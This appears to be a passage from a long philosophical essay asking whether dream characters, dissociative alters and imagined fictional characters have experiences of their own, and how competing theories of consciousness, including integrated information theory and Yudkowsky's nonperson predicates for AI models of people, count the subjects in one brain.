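People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, have two or more personalities that take turns controlling what they do, often with gaps in memory between them, even though no connections in their brains have been cut. Clinicians call the additional personalities alters. Some people regard alters as separate minds, while sceptics regard them as states of one disturbed mind, like panic attacks. Hypnosis was a common treatment for many years, and alters often first appeared under it, so sceptics can also suspect that some therapists helped to create the alters.

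Some clinicians think the disorder grows out of dreaming. Barrett (1995), in *The dream character as prototype for the multiple personality alter*, points to similarities between the two, including amnesia. She suggests that dreaming may even be a literal forerunner of the disorder, which would take over the mechanisms that healthy sleepers use to forget and to invent other identities. Franklin, in *Dreamlike thought and dream mode processes in the formation of personalities*, similarly proposes that a child under overwhelming trauma enters a dreamlike way of thinking and forms alters to cope with the trauma.

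If these proposals are correct, dream characters and alters are connected, but people could reason from that connection in either direction. Someone who is sure that alters are subjects will find it easier to believe that dream characters are too, while someone who is sure that dream characters have no experiences will find it easier to believe that alters are a performance the patient gives unknowingly.

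*Basic Concepts* (2019), a blog post, quotes two more specific reports from patients, both from a chapter by Barrett. In one, an alter says that she shows the main personality images of memories and of things she wants to do, and that the main personality sees them best while dreaming. In the other, a woman who owned no cats kept having nightmares about them, and one morning found cat hair all over the jogging suit she had slept in. An alter had apparently been active during the night, and the woman remembered this as a dream. The first report describes two subjects at once, if we take the alter at her word, but the second can be explained by one subject at a time, with a poor memory of what the other did.

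*Dreams in Dissociative Disorders* (Barrett, 1994) describes a more striking case. A patient's main personality remembered only hearing a girl scream for help in a dream. A nine-year-old alter remembered watching a man attack a smaller girl, and screaming. A teenage alter remembered finding them, hitting the man with a club so that he fell down dead, and leaving. In the younger alters' versions, he got up again. The accounts fit together well even where they disagree, because the teenager had left before he got up.

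This is the closest thing we have to several figures in one dream each giving their own account of it. We would expect such accounts if several subjects had been present and each had remembered its own part. But we would also expect them if one person had dreamed the scene once, perhaps without a clear point of view, and had later worked out how it would have looked to each personality, as a novelist can work out how a dinner party looks to each guest. The patient gave all the accounts after waking, to a therapist who was interested in alters, and there was no other record of the dream. Even if the alters do have separate memories, those memories may have become separate only when the patient recalled the dream.

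The patient differs from healthy dreamers in two ways that limit what the case can tell us about Johnson. More than one figure from the patient's dream could speak the next morning, whereas in a healthy person only one ever does. The dissociated personalities also seemed to keep things from each other, while ordinary dream characters often know what is in the dreamer's mind. If the patient did dream as several subjects, then a human brain with all its connections in place can support a second subject during sleep, which would seriously undermine the view that this is impossible. But the patient's condition is rare and follows severe trauma, so we would need some sign of the same separation in healthy dreamers before extending the finding to them. Tholey thought that forgotten dreams might be such a sign, but ordinary forgetting is enough to explain them, since people forget most of what they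 dream.

### Subsystems with experiences of their own

On the liberal reading of workspace theory, any small network with a bottleneck and a broadcast counts as conscious. If that reading is right, a brain might contain many subjects all the time, awake or asleep.

In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?* (2022), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer, Adam Shriver and Michael St. Jules examined the hypothesis that parts of a brain have experiences that are inaccessible to the subject who speaks. They were interested in how much human welfare should count relative to that of other animals. If larger brains contain more of these hidden subjects, one might argue that each human deserves extra weight. They recommended against acting on the hypothesis.

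The hypothesis is hard to test because hidden subjects would not contribute to anything the person says about their experience. We therefore can't find them by asking, and we can learn about experience from brain scans only where we can match the scans with someone's reports. Support for the hypothesis has to come almost entirely from theory, and it depends on reading the theories liberally. A critic could object, as Searle did using the example of his stomach, that the same reasoning would attribute minds to parts of the body that plainly have none.

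But if the hypothesis is true, the nesting premise would be much easier to accept, because subjects inside other subjects would be ordinary. It would still give very little support to the idea that Johnson's *opponent* had experiences. There is no reason to expect a network that sorts faces or regulates the heartbeat to have the experiences of a man winning an argument. The opponent could be one of the hidden subjects only if the boundaries of some subsystem matched those of the character, so that the triumph, the retorts and the view of Johnson across the room all belonged to the same network. The networks that theorists have in mind also last longer than a dream character. If one of them had experiences while Johnson was asleep, it presumably went on having them after he woke, when the opponent was gone.

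## Accepting that dreamed and imagined characters have experiences

A computationalist who can't find a false premise in the argument could accept its conclusion. Johnson's opponent would then have been a man who existed for a few minutes, won an argument, enjoyed it, and stopped existing when Johnson woke up. Few people have defended this view, and those who come closest mostly don't claim that the characters in ordinary dreams have experiences.

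### Who comes close to accepting it

Tholey recommended treating dream characters as if they were conscious, mainly for the sake of the dreamer's health. He believed that a hostile character often personifies a part of the dreamer's personality that has become cut off from the rest, and that talking with the character helps that part rejoin. This could be good advice even if no character ever felt anything, because the dreamer benefits by no longer having nightmares. Someone who thought the character was a separate subject might even worry that it would cease to exist once it rejoined the rest of the personality.

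Tholey also writes that a dream character may well say it is conscious when the dreamer asks. It may add that it doubts the dreamer is, because the dreamer asks such stupid questions. A brain that had merely learned how people talk could also produce this answer.

Notes from the Wired argues that we can't observe anyone else's experiences, so we attribute them to friends and dolphins based on their behaviour. Dream characters hold conversations and cry out when shot, so it seems inconsistent to treat them differently. But a friend has a separate brain, as LaBerge pointed out to Tholey, whereas a dream character's cry could come entirely from the dreamer. The blog concludes that perhaps we should give dream characters some moral consideration, as we do intelligent animals, though it doesn't claim to have shown that they are conscious.

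*Mental Models Of People Can Be People* goes furthest, though it is about waking imagination. Its author is fairly confident that their own characters qualify as people when they put a little effort into them, and suspects that this is common among writers. This view rests partly on a theory that an experience is just data together with what the brain does with the data. The difference between seeing red and seeing green would then be the sum of the differences in how the brain computes with each. A commenter objects that nothing about data gives us any reason to think it is experience, so the theory is simple only because it leaves out what it was supposed to explain. The author replies that the theory really does remove their own confusion. That may be true, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the sufficiency premise.

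Another commenter reaches a similar view by comparing imagined people with the characters that language models play. A short instruction telling a language model who it is can be enough to give it a consistent "mask", very different from others it might have worn. The commenter suggests that if a person's ordinary self is also a mask, then an imagined person is the same kind of thing, except that it may have less experience and self-awareness, or no control over the body. This argument depends almost entirely on the premise that an ordinary self is a mask. Someone who thinks that a self is a lasting process, with states that persist when it isn't talking, has no reason to accept that an improvised character is also a self.

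### Short lives with long memories

If dream characters have experiences, some of them have very short lives. Dreams can seem to last for years, but *Dreams Don't Matter Morally* quotes LaBerge and Howard Rheingold, who think dreams create this impression the way a play does. The stage lights go out when it is midnight in the story and come back on when it is morning, and the audience accepts that a night has passed. The essay adds that dream time seems to pass at about the normal rate when lucid dreamers carry out set tasks. A character in a ten-minute dream therefore probably has at most ten minutes of experience, even if it talks about having spent forty years at sea.

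Such a character would have memories of events that never happened. A computationalist can accept this fairly easily, since a newly made copy of a human brain would also remember a childhood it never had. But if the dreaming brain invents the character's years at sea only when the dreamer asks about them, the character has no memories of those years until then.

It would also be hard to say when a character's life ends. According to *Mental Models Of People Can Be People*, a modelled person dies when nobody will ever compute them again. Johnson couldn't have known on waking whether his opponent had died or had only been interrupted, because the same man might return in a dream ten years later with his beliefs and grudges intact.

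The conclusion would also be hard to limit to dream characters. Notes from the Wired argues that anyone who gives dream people moral consideration must also give it to the people they imagine while awake, for example when they go over an old conversation. The only difference it identifies is that imagined people feel more like part of oneself, which it considers morally irrelevant. A computationalist could point to a better difference, how much modelling the brain does in each case, but this could easily favour the imagined person, because a dreaming brain has a few minutes to produce a stranger while a novelist may spend three years with the same character.

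### Characters who disobey their authors

The English children's author Enid Blyton wrote that her characters sometimes made jokes that had her laughing as she typed. She would think that she couldn't have thought of such a joke in a hundred years, and then wonder, "Well, who did think of it, then?" Johnson answered much the same question about his dream by saying that he had supplied the wit himself. Taylor, Hodges and Kohanyi quote Blyton and other novelists in *The Illusion of Independent Agency* (2003). One of them, the crime writer Sara Paretsky, said that her plot required her detective to go to prison, but the detective refused until Paretsky promised her true love.

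To find out whether such experiences are limited to famous authors, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had been writing fiction for at least five years, only 17 of whom had published anything. The recruitment notices did not mention independent characters. The interviewers asked each writer about a favourite or especially vivid character, starting with general questions and moving to more pointed ones, such as whether the character had ever seemed to be writing the story. Forty-six writers (92%) described at least one experience of a character thinking or acting independently. One woman said that her husband had complained about a character who got up at night and drank all the milk. The researchers rated these experiences as minimal for 22 writers, moderate for 19 and extensive for five.

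The more pointed questions may have encouraged people to say yes, and the 92% includes many people whose experiences were slight. But writers also mention such experiences without prompting. When a website asked its users how they brought characters to life, 219 people replied, and about a quarter of their suggestions involved watching the characters or talking to them. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin Minds of Their Own* (2008) reports on interviews that distinguished writers gave to the *Paris Review*. Of the 33 who answered a question about whether they made discoveries while writing, 30 said they did, and these discoveries included characters behaving unexpectedly.

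Foxwell, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2020), in *I've learned I need to treat my characters like people*, surveyed 181 writers attending the Edinburgh International Book Festival in 2014 or 2018. Of these, 63% said they heard their characters' voices and 61% described characters acting of their own accord. Only 13% described a character as consistently independent. For 27%, the independence appeared only after the story had reached a certain point, and for 22% it was occasional. About 15% could talk with their characters without taking on the part of another character. These percentages are probably too high for writers in general, because only 12% of those invited took part, and the invitation said the survey was about characters' voices.

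Both groups of researchers explain the experience without a second mind. Taylor and colleagues compare it to driving. A learner has to think about every gear change, but an experienced driver can hold a conversation while the driving seems to happen automatically. Someone who spends years imagining people may similarly stop noticing the work of imagining them. Foxwell and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the writer comes to know a particular character so well that the brain predicts the character's responses automatically. One writer compared the experience to seeing a dress in a shop window and hearing your mother's voice say that it won't wash. This explanation fits the finding that characters most often start to seem independent partway through a book.

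*Mental Models Of People Can Be People* counts writers' reports of being surprised by their characters as some evidence that such people are common. But surprise is weak evidence of another subject, whether writers or lucid dreamers report it. The surveys support something closer to the modelling premise, since they suggest that many brains can model a familiar person without deliberate effort, and that the result can feel like someone else's doing. This fits dreams about a familiar person, such as one's mother, better than dreams about strangers, whom the brain hasn't had months to practise modelling.

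The surveys also weaken the one-stream objection a little. Much like the commenter who raised it, 22% of the writers in Foxwell's survey described perceiving the story through a character's senses or inhabiting the character. But 33% said that the characters' voices were clearly distinct from their own inner speech, often as if the voices belonged to somebody else. So people differ in how imagining a character feels, and one person's introspection can't settle what happens in everyone's brain. (Almost none of the writers believed that their characters were real.)

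### Whether ending a character is a death

*Mental Models Of People Can Be People* argues that creating a modelled person and then letting it end is "a form of murder", so it is best not to create such people at all. In the comments, the author says creating them can be acceptable, as having children can be, if you give them the best life you can. That includes keeping them going for as long as you live, letting them interact with the world, and not lying to them.

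One commenter doubts that it is bad when a character stops existing. Death usually hurts, people dread it, and it harms those left behind. If someone had a pleasant life, never feared death, and then vanished painlessly, it isn't obvious that this would be worse than never having existed. The author replies that death is bad in itself, even if it is painless and nobody notices.

Most people would agree with the author that it is wrong to kill a hermit painlessly in his sleep, but a natural explanation is that the hermit loses years of life and the chance to do things he wanted to do. Johnson's opponent had little of this kind to lose, because the dream would have ended within minutes whatever Johnson did, and as far as anyone knows the opponent wanted only to win the argument. Another commenter makes a similar point about tulpas, which are imagined companions that some people deliberately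 cultivate and come to experience as having their own will. When a human being dies, the memories are lost, the brain stops working, and the person can no longer bring about what they want. Only the last of these happens when a tulpa ends, because the host keeps the memories and the brain.

This reply works less well if the character did want to go on existing, and it would be hard to find out whether it did. Notes from the Wired points out that dream people may have interests quite unlike ours, which might not include continuing to exist. It also warns against dismissing a subject because its life is short. Nobody thinks we may do as we like with a newborn baby because it has only a few days to live and no surviving family. And if a drug made one dream last fifty years, most people wouldn't start treating its characters as persons because of that. The baby also has no plans for the future,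 so a critic who says that only a being with plans can be wronged has to explain why the baby is an exception. But this example shows only that short-lived subjects matter, not that a painless end is as bad for them as murder is for an adult.

The post's objection to lying is harder to apply to dreams. The author thinks it is wrong to let a character believe that it lives in an ordinary world and has a certain job, when it is a mental model in a world with a tiny population. A commenter answers that these beliefs are true within the fiction, and asks what harm the supposed lie does. A person who doesn't know that they are dreaming can't be lying to the characters about this, because the dreamer is making the same mistake. Sometimes the characters seem to deceive the dreamer instead. Tholey reports that some try to talk the dreamer out of suspecting that it is a dream, while others point out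 that it is one.

Following the post's advice would have drawbacks for real people. One commenter asks how you could make an honest promise without imagining yourself having to keep it, or ask for a favour without imagining how the other person would hear it. Some critics see the advice as a ban on thinking, and the author replies that only sufficiently detailed models count. This makes the advice easier to follow, but it leaves people to guess when they are imagining a friend's feelings in too much detail.

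### Pain, and responsibility for it

A creature with a short life and no plans can still suffer, and a minute of pain is bad for a mouse even if it has no ambitions for the following week. So anyone who accepts that dream characters have experiences should probably worry more about what happens to them during nightmares than about waking up. The essay on Notes from the Wired began with a dream about a dying girl, and its author wonders whether waking up was a mercy, since the girl vanished before the agony began.

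How much pain there could be depends partly on how intense dreams are. *Dreams Don't Matter Morally* quotes Harri Besceli's guess that an average minute of dreaming is three to five times as good or bad as an average minute awake. The essay argues against this, noting that its author has had thousands of terrible dreams without lasting harm, and woke from a dream of a father's sudden death feeling quite cheerful. It also argues that if dreams exist to help us learn, a faint copy of an emotion would be enough, and feeling the full emotion every night would do damage.

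That is a reasonable argument about dreamers, but it is not conclusive even for them, because an intense experience can leave no trace if the brain doesn't store it. The argument is harder to apply to dream characters, because they don't wake up and we can't check whether the experience did them lasting harm. Still, if there are good reasons for the brain to keep the dreamer's terror faint, the same reasons apply to a character's terror, especially if both depend on the same emotional circuits.

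Dreamers might also say that none of this is their fault, since they don't choose their dreams. Reid (2024), in *Dreams and Ethics*, argues that people can sometimes be responsible for what they do in non-lucid dreams, such as cheating on a partner, if they could have predicted what they would dream and taken steps to prevent it. He is writing about the dreamer's conduct, but his reasoning also applies to the welfare of dream characters. A man who knows that a certain film always gives him violent nightmares, and watches it at bedtime, has some control over whether anyone suffers in them, and a lucid dreamer who attacks a character for fun has much more.

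Dreamers can't control most of their dreams, so they usually aren't to blame for what the characters suffer, but the suffering is no less bad. Nobody is to blame for an earthquake either, and people still have reason to build safer houses. Novelists have less of an excuse, because they choose to write the torture scene, even if the character complains.

### An example with invented numbers

Someone who is unsure whether dream characters have experiences might try to weight their possible suffering by its probability. In an example with invented numbers, two characters in a woman's nightmares each appear to suffer for five minutes every night, which adds up to 3,650 minutes a year. If they have experiences at all, their suffering is a tenth as intense as it would be in waking life. A relaxation exercise would halve their suffering, but the boredom and effort would be as bad for her as 60 minutes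 of waking suffering a year.

If $p$ is the probability that the characters have experiences, the expected amount of suffering that the exercise prevents, in waking minutes per year, is

$$p \times 3650 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 182.5\,p.$$

| Probability that the characters have experiences | Suffering prevented, on average | More than the 60-minute cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91 minutes | Yes |
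| 10% | 18 minutes | No |
| 1% | Just under 2 minutes | No |
| 0.01% | About 1 second | No |

The exercise is worth doing for the characters' sake only if $p$ is above about 33%. If their suffering would be as intense as waking suffering, the threshold falls to about 3%. If it would be a hundredth as intense, the exercise isn't worth doing for their sake even if they certainly have experiences. It might still be worth doing for her own sake, since they are her nightmares. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on $p$ and the intensity of the characters' suffering, and nobody knows how to estimate either. The example also leaves out any pleasure the characters might have, as Johnson's opponent would have had if he felt anything.

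The number of people who dream doesn't change this result. If eight billion people did the exercise, the suffering prevented and the boredom endured would both be eight billion times as great. The number does matter for something we need to do only once, such as research into whether dream characters have experiences. Even if the probability that they do is one in a million, eight billion dreamers like this woman would produce an expected five and a half years of suffering every year. That may be a reason to fund the research, but a funder can't use it to decide where to start, because the same arithmetic would support research into any other improbable kind of suffering that might be common enough.

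### People modelled inside an artificial mind

The same worry applies to AIs that try to predict what people will do. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that looks for the most accurate possible model of the humans around it. The AI needs to predict what they say, including about their own experiences. The most accurate model may be a simulation so detailed that it is itself a person, and that says it is conscious for much the same reasons as the human does. The AI might consider trillions of such models while looking for the right one. If the models were people, they would "die when they are disproven".

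This resembles the argument in Notes from the Wired that evolution would favour brains that simulate other people's consciousness. But the argument is more plausible for Yudkowsky's AI, which has far more computing power than a brain and doesn't have to settle for a model that is just good enough. Yudkowsky answers the objection that the AI's models would be too abstract to be conscious by saying that this would be very convenient, and asking how anyone could know it.

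His proposed safeguard is a test that he calls a nonperson predicate. If the test $N$ gives the result 0 for a model $x$, then $x$ is definitely not a person:

$$N(x) = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad x \text{ is not a person}.$$

If the result is 1, $x$ might or might not be a person, and the AI should avoid running it. The test must return 1 for every person, but it may also return 1 for any number of things that aren't people. It is easier to design than a full theory of consciousness because it only has to recognise some of the things that aren't people. Yudkowsky says he has only trivial tests of this kind.

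Whether discarding the models would be as bad as he fears depends on the same questions as whether a dream character's death is bad. One commenter on *Seq Rerun Nonperson Predicates*, a page for rereading the December 2008 post, asks how long someone has to live before the joy in their life makes up for the sadness of their death. Another reader asks whether being a person is all or nothing, given that we care less about dogs than about people, and even less about flies. If personhood comes in degrees, a model or a dream character might matter a little, but less than we do.

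A third reader applies the worry to human authors, who are often told to be cruel to their characters. The reader suggests, a little nervously, that this is probably all right because the simulations in our heads aren't detailed enough to be people. A nonperson predicate could confirm this if we had one that applied to brains. Such a test might count anything without lasting states of its own as a nonperson, which would include Johnson's opponent if Johnson's brain improvised him one line at a time. But to trust the result, we would have to be sure that every subject of experience has such states, and we would have to know how Johnson's brain produced the man.

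## How non-computational theories answer the same question

The argument from dream characters depends on the sufficiency premise, so anyone who rejects computational theories of consciousness can reject the argument, but its conclusion might be true anyway. Someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue or the brain's physical structure still has to explain why Johnson had experiences during his dream and the opponent in it had none.

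### The right material

Biological naturalism is the best-known alternative. In Searle's original version, conscious states are higher-level properties of processes in neurons. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the name in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, the way engineers separate software from hardware. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signals are tied to keeping the cell alive. Cells also constantly rebuild themselves, whereas a car factory makes only cars. Seth connects this to experience through predictive processing. Some of the brain's predictions are about the condition of the body, and they mainly help control it. He thinks emotions may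 depend on these predictions, so that feeling afraid is part of how an animal stays alive.

These are reasons to doubt that a computer program could have experiences, but living brain tissue produced Johnson's opponent, just as it produced Johnson's own experiences.

Some people answer the objection that simulated storms are not wet by saying that such a storm might feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth replies that this assumes computation is enough for experience. His reply is fair when applied to a computer, but dreamed rain can feel wet to a dreamer because a living brain produces the feeling. If Johnson had dreamed that he and his opponent were arguing in the rain, one living brain would have produced both men, and Seth's reply would not explain why only one of them felt wet.

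Other views that emphasise material have the same difficulty. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology*, Block argues in a paper that the biological processes underlying the brain's computations may be necessary for consciousness. Those processes also underlay whatever computations produced the opponent in Johnson's dream. Campero and colleagues mention the view that a conscious thing must be part of a living system, however it is organised. Any process in his brain that made up the opponent would meet that condition.

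Searle could say that the dream was a single experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) cite him in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* as holding that a unified field of consciousness contains exactly one experience. The opponent's face and voice would then be features of Johnson's experience, much as they are for Revonsuo and his colleagues. But Johnson's brain could still have produced a second field of consciousness.

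A better reply is that the living tissue only represented the opponent. The same reply applies to the drug case, in which someone simulates a human being molecule by molecule in their head. The host's neurons are alive, but the simulated person's cells are not, because they use no oxygen and repair nothing. A biological naturalist can therefore deny that the simulated person feels anything, which a strict computationalist can't do. The reply fails if some of the host's own neurons directly make up a second mind with its own perceptions and feelings, because those neurons would be as alive as any others. So a biological naturalist also needs to know whether Johnson's brain only represented the opponent.

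### One body and one metabolism

Seth leaves open what distinguishes conscious living systems from the rest, but his account suggests counting subjects by the bodies being regulated. He proposes that we can think of every experience as combining signals from the body and its surroundings to regulate the body and guide actions that matter for survival. Johnson had one body to regulate, and his mortification may have quickened its pulse. His opponent had no body, and the opponent's triumph did nothing to keep him alive.

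This is a more promising reason to count one subject, and Seth did not introduce it to deal with dreams. But a single body doesn't guarantee a single subject. Some conjoined twins have two heads on one trunk and are clearly two people. If Sperry was right about split-brain patients, two subjects can depend on the same heart. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that an octopus's arms work partly independently of its head, and ask whether an octopus is one subject or nine. *Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer 2024) discusses doubts about the usual assumption that each animal contains just one subject.

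A subject might not need a body. Seth finds it conceivable that consciousness requires biology but not a body or surroundings to act on. He mentions cerebral organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from cells, which typically have neither. If an organoid could have experiences, the lack of its own body would hardly prevent a network in a sleeping brain from having them.

Counting metabolisms is no easier. Johnson was one living system if we go by his blood supply, but Seth stresses that every neuron also maintains itself, and by that standard Johnson was billions of living systems. Seth also cites the biochemist Nick Lane, who looks for the physical basis of feeling in the electrical potential that even a bacterium maintains across its membrane. If that potential were enough for feeling, a human body would contain an enormous number of subjects, but none of them would be a man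 enjoying his victory in an argument.

The opponent most clearly lacked self-maintenance. As far as we know, nothing in Johnson's brain worked to keep him existing as the opponent. When the dream ended, the cells that had produced him stayed alive and did something else. A biological naturalist could therefore say that only whole organisms are subjects. This would exclude dream characters, but it is a stronger claim than that only living systems are conscious. It would also exclude the second subject that Sperry found in his patients, so it needs support other than our reluctance to believe in conscious dream characters.

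The commentaries on Seth's article provide little of that support. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, accepts biological naturalism but thinks Seth gives prediction too large a role. A male funnel-web spider can spend decades in his den catching passing prey, and he would meet fewer surprises if he stayed there, but he has to leave to mate. A coral that releases its eggs or sperm at the right moment never finds out whether this worked. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the purpose of action is to get things done, whether or not it makes the senses more predictable. He may well be right, but this makes it harder to explain the difference between Johnson and his opponent by what their experiences were for, because neither man's dreamed gestures had any effect in the bedroom where Johnson was sleeping.

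Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that many of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living things only for now, since engineers could build machines with them. He proposes to define biological naturalism without the word "life", as the claim that no mathematical description of an organism's organization captures what it takes to feel pain. But he keeps Putnam's condition that a creature in pain can't consist of parts that each have the relevant organization. So if a dreamer's brain did divide into two parts, each with the organization that pain requires, Kleiner's definition would count this as a failure of functionalism and therefore as support for biological naturalism, even though it wouldn't show whether being alive matters.

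Other critics reject Seth's restriction of consciousness to living things. *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to his use of predictive processing to rule out conscious machines, and *Diverse Intelligence* argues that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on which materials can support consciousness. If these critics are right, more kinds of things could be subjects, but we would still not know how many subjects one sleeping brain contains.

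### Integrated information and exclusion

Integrated information theory does include a rule for counting subjects. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) begin with features they think every experience must have, such as existing for the one who has it and forming a whole with definite limits. They then ask what a physical system must be like to account for these features.

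Integrated information theory answers in terms of cause–effect power, the ability of a system's parts to affect one another and be affected. To measure how far a system has this power as a whole, we calculate how much of its power over itself would be destroyed by each way of cutting it into parts. The system's integrated information, written $\varphi_s$, is based on the cut that makes the least difference. If two halves of a system never affect each other, its integrated information is zero, because separating them destroys none of that power.

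Many overlapping sets of neurons in a brain could score above zero. The exclusion postulate selects among them. A set of units $S$ is a complex, the physical basis of a conscious subject, only if

$$\varphi_s(S) > \varphi_s(S') \quad \text{for every other set } S' \text{ that shares a unit with } S.$$

This version of the condition follows *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) but leaves out the state of the system. After finding the highest-scoring set, we remove its units and look for the highest-scoring set among those that remain. Larger sets don't always score higher. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues with three connected units, a pair scores 0.17 and all three together score 0.13, so the pair is a complex and the full set is not.

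The rule does not limit a brain to one subject. *System Integrated Information* (2022) describes a network of eight units that divides into complexes of five, two and one. A dreamer and a character could both be subjects if they shared no neurons. But a character seems likely to use the dreamer's neurons for language, memory and emotion, in which case at most one of the two could be a subject.

Suppose Johnson's brain had only three relevant regions. Only Johnson used region J, only the opponent used region O, and both used region S. The table gives invented scores for three possible dreams.

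| Regions | Ordinary dream | Tightly connected dream | Dominant opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| J and S | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| O and S | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| J, S and O | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| J and O | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| S alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| O alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complexes | J with S; O | All three regions together | O with S; J |

In the ordinary dream, J and S together have the highest score, so Johnson is a subject. The opponent is not, because his wit and feelings depended on S, which is part of Johnson's physical basis. Region O counts as a tiny subject of its own, but with a score of 1 and no access to language or emotion, it is very unlikely to experience what a man enjoying an argument would. In the tightly connected dream there is one subject, and its physical basis includes everything that produced the opponent.

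In the third dream, which is more troubling, the opponent has the higher score, so he gets the shared region and Johnson is left with J. J and S still score 8 together, as in the ordinary dream, but they no longer form a subject. Integrated information theory therefore excludes dream characters only when the dreamer's own set of neurons has the higher score. It seems reasonable to expect this in human dreams, but nobody has measured it. Albantakis and colleagues apply their method to simulated networks that are far simpler than a sleeping brain.

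The rule looks stranger when sets tie. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper, if the top-scoring sets tie and all overlap, the next best set without a tied rival wins. If O and S scored exactly 8 in the ordinary dream, neither man's set would form a complex, and the three regions together would win with a score of 6. If the opponent's score were slightly lower, Johnson's set would form a complex again. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object to such sharp lines because they let a tiny difference in structure make a very large difference to the number of subjects.

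The reasons for exclusion are also open to doubt. Albantakis and colleagues argue that every experience is definite. If I see a room, my experience includes what is in view and leaves out the wall behind my head. That seems true of the contents of one experience, but Johnson's experience could have had definite limits, with no triumph in it, while an overlapping set of neurons had another definite experience. To rule this out, they need a further principle, that "what exists is what exists the most". They offer it as a good explanation, and someone who doesn't find it obvious has little reason to accept it.

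*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) reports that integrated information theory had no exclusion postulate until its third version, so complexes could overlap and one system could contain several. It also points out that if a set of neurons and a set of larger brain regions had the same maximum score, the postulate would not determine which was the location of the experience. Still, the theory's supporters have a stated rule that applies to dreams, even if it is hard to justify and impossible to apply in practice.

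### If nobody has experiences in the strict sense

Illusionists deny that anyone has experiences in the sense philosophers usually intend, and hold that we are under an illusion about our own minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that one could read Dennett's illusionism as implying that there are never any conscious subjects. On that reading, the sufficiency premise is false because no computation produces experience. It also follows that the opponent felt no triumph and Johnson felt no mortification.

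Most people who hear this will want to know how Johnson differed from a stone. According to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, Keith Frankish denies that anything is conscious in a technical sense but allows that some things are conscious in a weaker sense. We can then ask whether the opponent was conscious in the weaker sense. If the illusion is a brain representing itself as having experiences, this is much the same question that attention schema theory raised. Illusionism makes the question less mysterious, but it doesn't settle whether the opponent had the illusion as well as Johnson.

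Dennett's positive account suggests that this may have no exact answer. He compared consciousness to fame, arguing that a brain process is conscious to the extent that it influences other processes. People can be famous in one circle and unknown in another, and the circles can overlap. Perhaps the process behind the opponent's next move influenced the processes that produced his speech but not those that Johnson later used to describe the dream.

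### When there is no definite number of subjects

Schwitzgebel and Nelson generalise this idea. They use "subject" for a bundle of experiences that someone has together, and argue that the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number. On almost any scientific theory, consciousness depends on complicated processes that can be partly separate and partly joined. They mention the Hogan twins, whose brains overlap and who can report each other's sensory experiences.

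One of their arguments, which they take from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, imagines joining two conscious brains one connection at a time until there is a single subject. We can adapt it to dreams by starting with a dreamer whose brain uses separate neurons to run a character with its own memories and feelings. We then add connections between those neurons and the rest, one by one, until the character's feelings are just some of the dreamer's. If there were two subjects at the start and one at the end, either a single connection removed a subject or at some stage there were neither definitely two subjects nor definitely one. The second option is easier to believe. Human dreamers could be at that stage, since their characters share so much with them.

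Characters could also be borderline cases for different reasons. A sketchy character that is separate from the dreamer might fall between being no subject and being one, while a detailed character that shares most of the dreamer's mind might fall between being a second subject and being part of the dreamer. Improving the model of the sketchy character would tend to make it a subject. For the detailed character, it would matter more to cut some of its connections to the dreamer.

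Schwitzgebel and Nelson also consider overlapping experiences. In their example, two beings share a million experiences, but a green dot appears only to one and a red dot only to the other. They think this is plausibly one subject who is very slightly disunified. Johnson's dream could have been similar. The room and the voices might have been experienced together with his mortification, and also together with the opponent's triumph, although nobody felt the mortification and the triumph together. Then somebody would have felt the triumph, even though he was not clearly a separate person from Johnson.

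It is very hard to imagine what this would be like. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine it is unfair, because we are trying to fit experiences that don't go together into one act of imagination. That answers this objection, but they mention another. If the unity of experience is fundamental, and nothing fundamental is vague, then it can't be vague whether two experiences belong together. A defender of indeterminate numbers has to deny one of those two premises. Dennett would have denied that unity is fundamental.

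In an earlier paper, *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson discuss mental activity that falls between introspection and communication. Johnson hearing his opponent's retort might be an example. If there was one subject, he was becoming aware of his own thought, and if there were two, one man was talking to another. If the number was indeterminate, neither description is quite right.

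This view replaces the question of whether a dream contained a second subject with questions about how closely the processes in the brain were connected. It doesn't tell us whether anything in the dream felt like triumph, which may matter more. It also makes it hard to weigh suffering by counting those who suffer. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* asks whether, if China as a whole were a mind, China without one of its citizens would be another mind with its own moral weight. Similarly, it would be strange to count a dreamer's pain again for every overlapping set of neurons that included it.

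### Whether this is a special problem for computationalism

Theories that disagree about what produces experience all have trouble saying how many subjects there are. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* argues that if people are purely physical, it is hard to avoid the absurd result that many subjects near you have almost the same experiences as you, and that some of them may be parts of you. Replacing computationalism with another physical theory does not avoid this problem.

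For ordinary human dreams, then, the objection doesn't count against computationalism in particular. A biological naturalist and a computationalist can both say that Johnson's brain only represented his opponent, and if that turns out to be false, both have to explain why the brain did not contain a second subject. The computationalist may find this easier in one respect, because separate workspaces and memories are the kind of thing that could distinguish one subject from another, while being made of living tissue is not.

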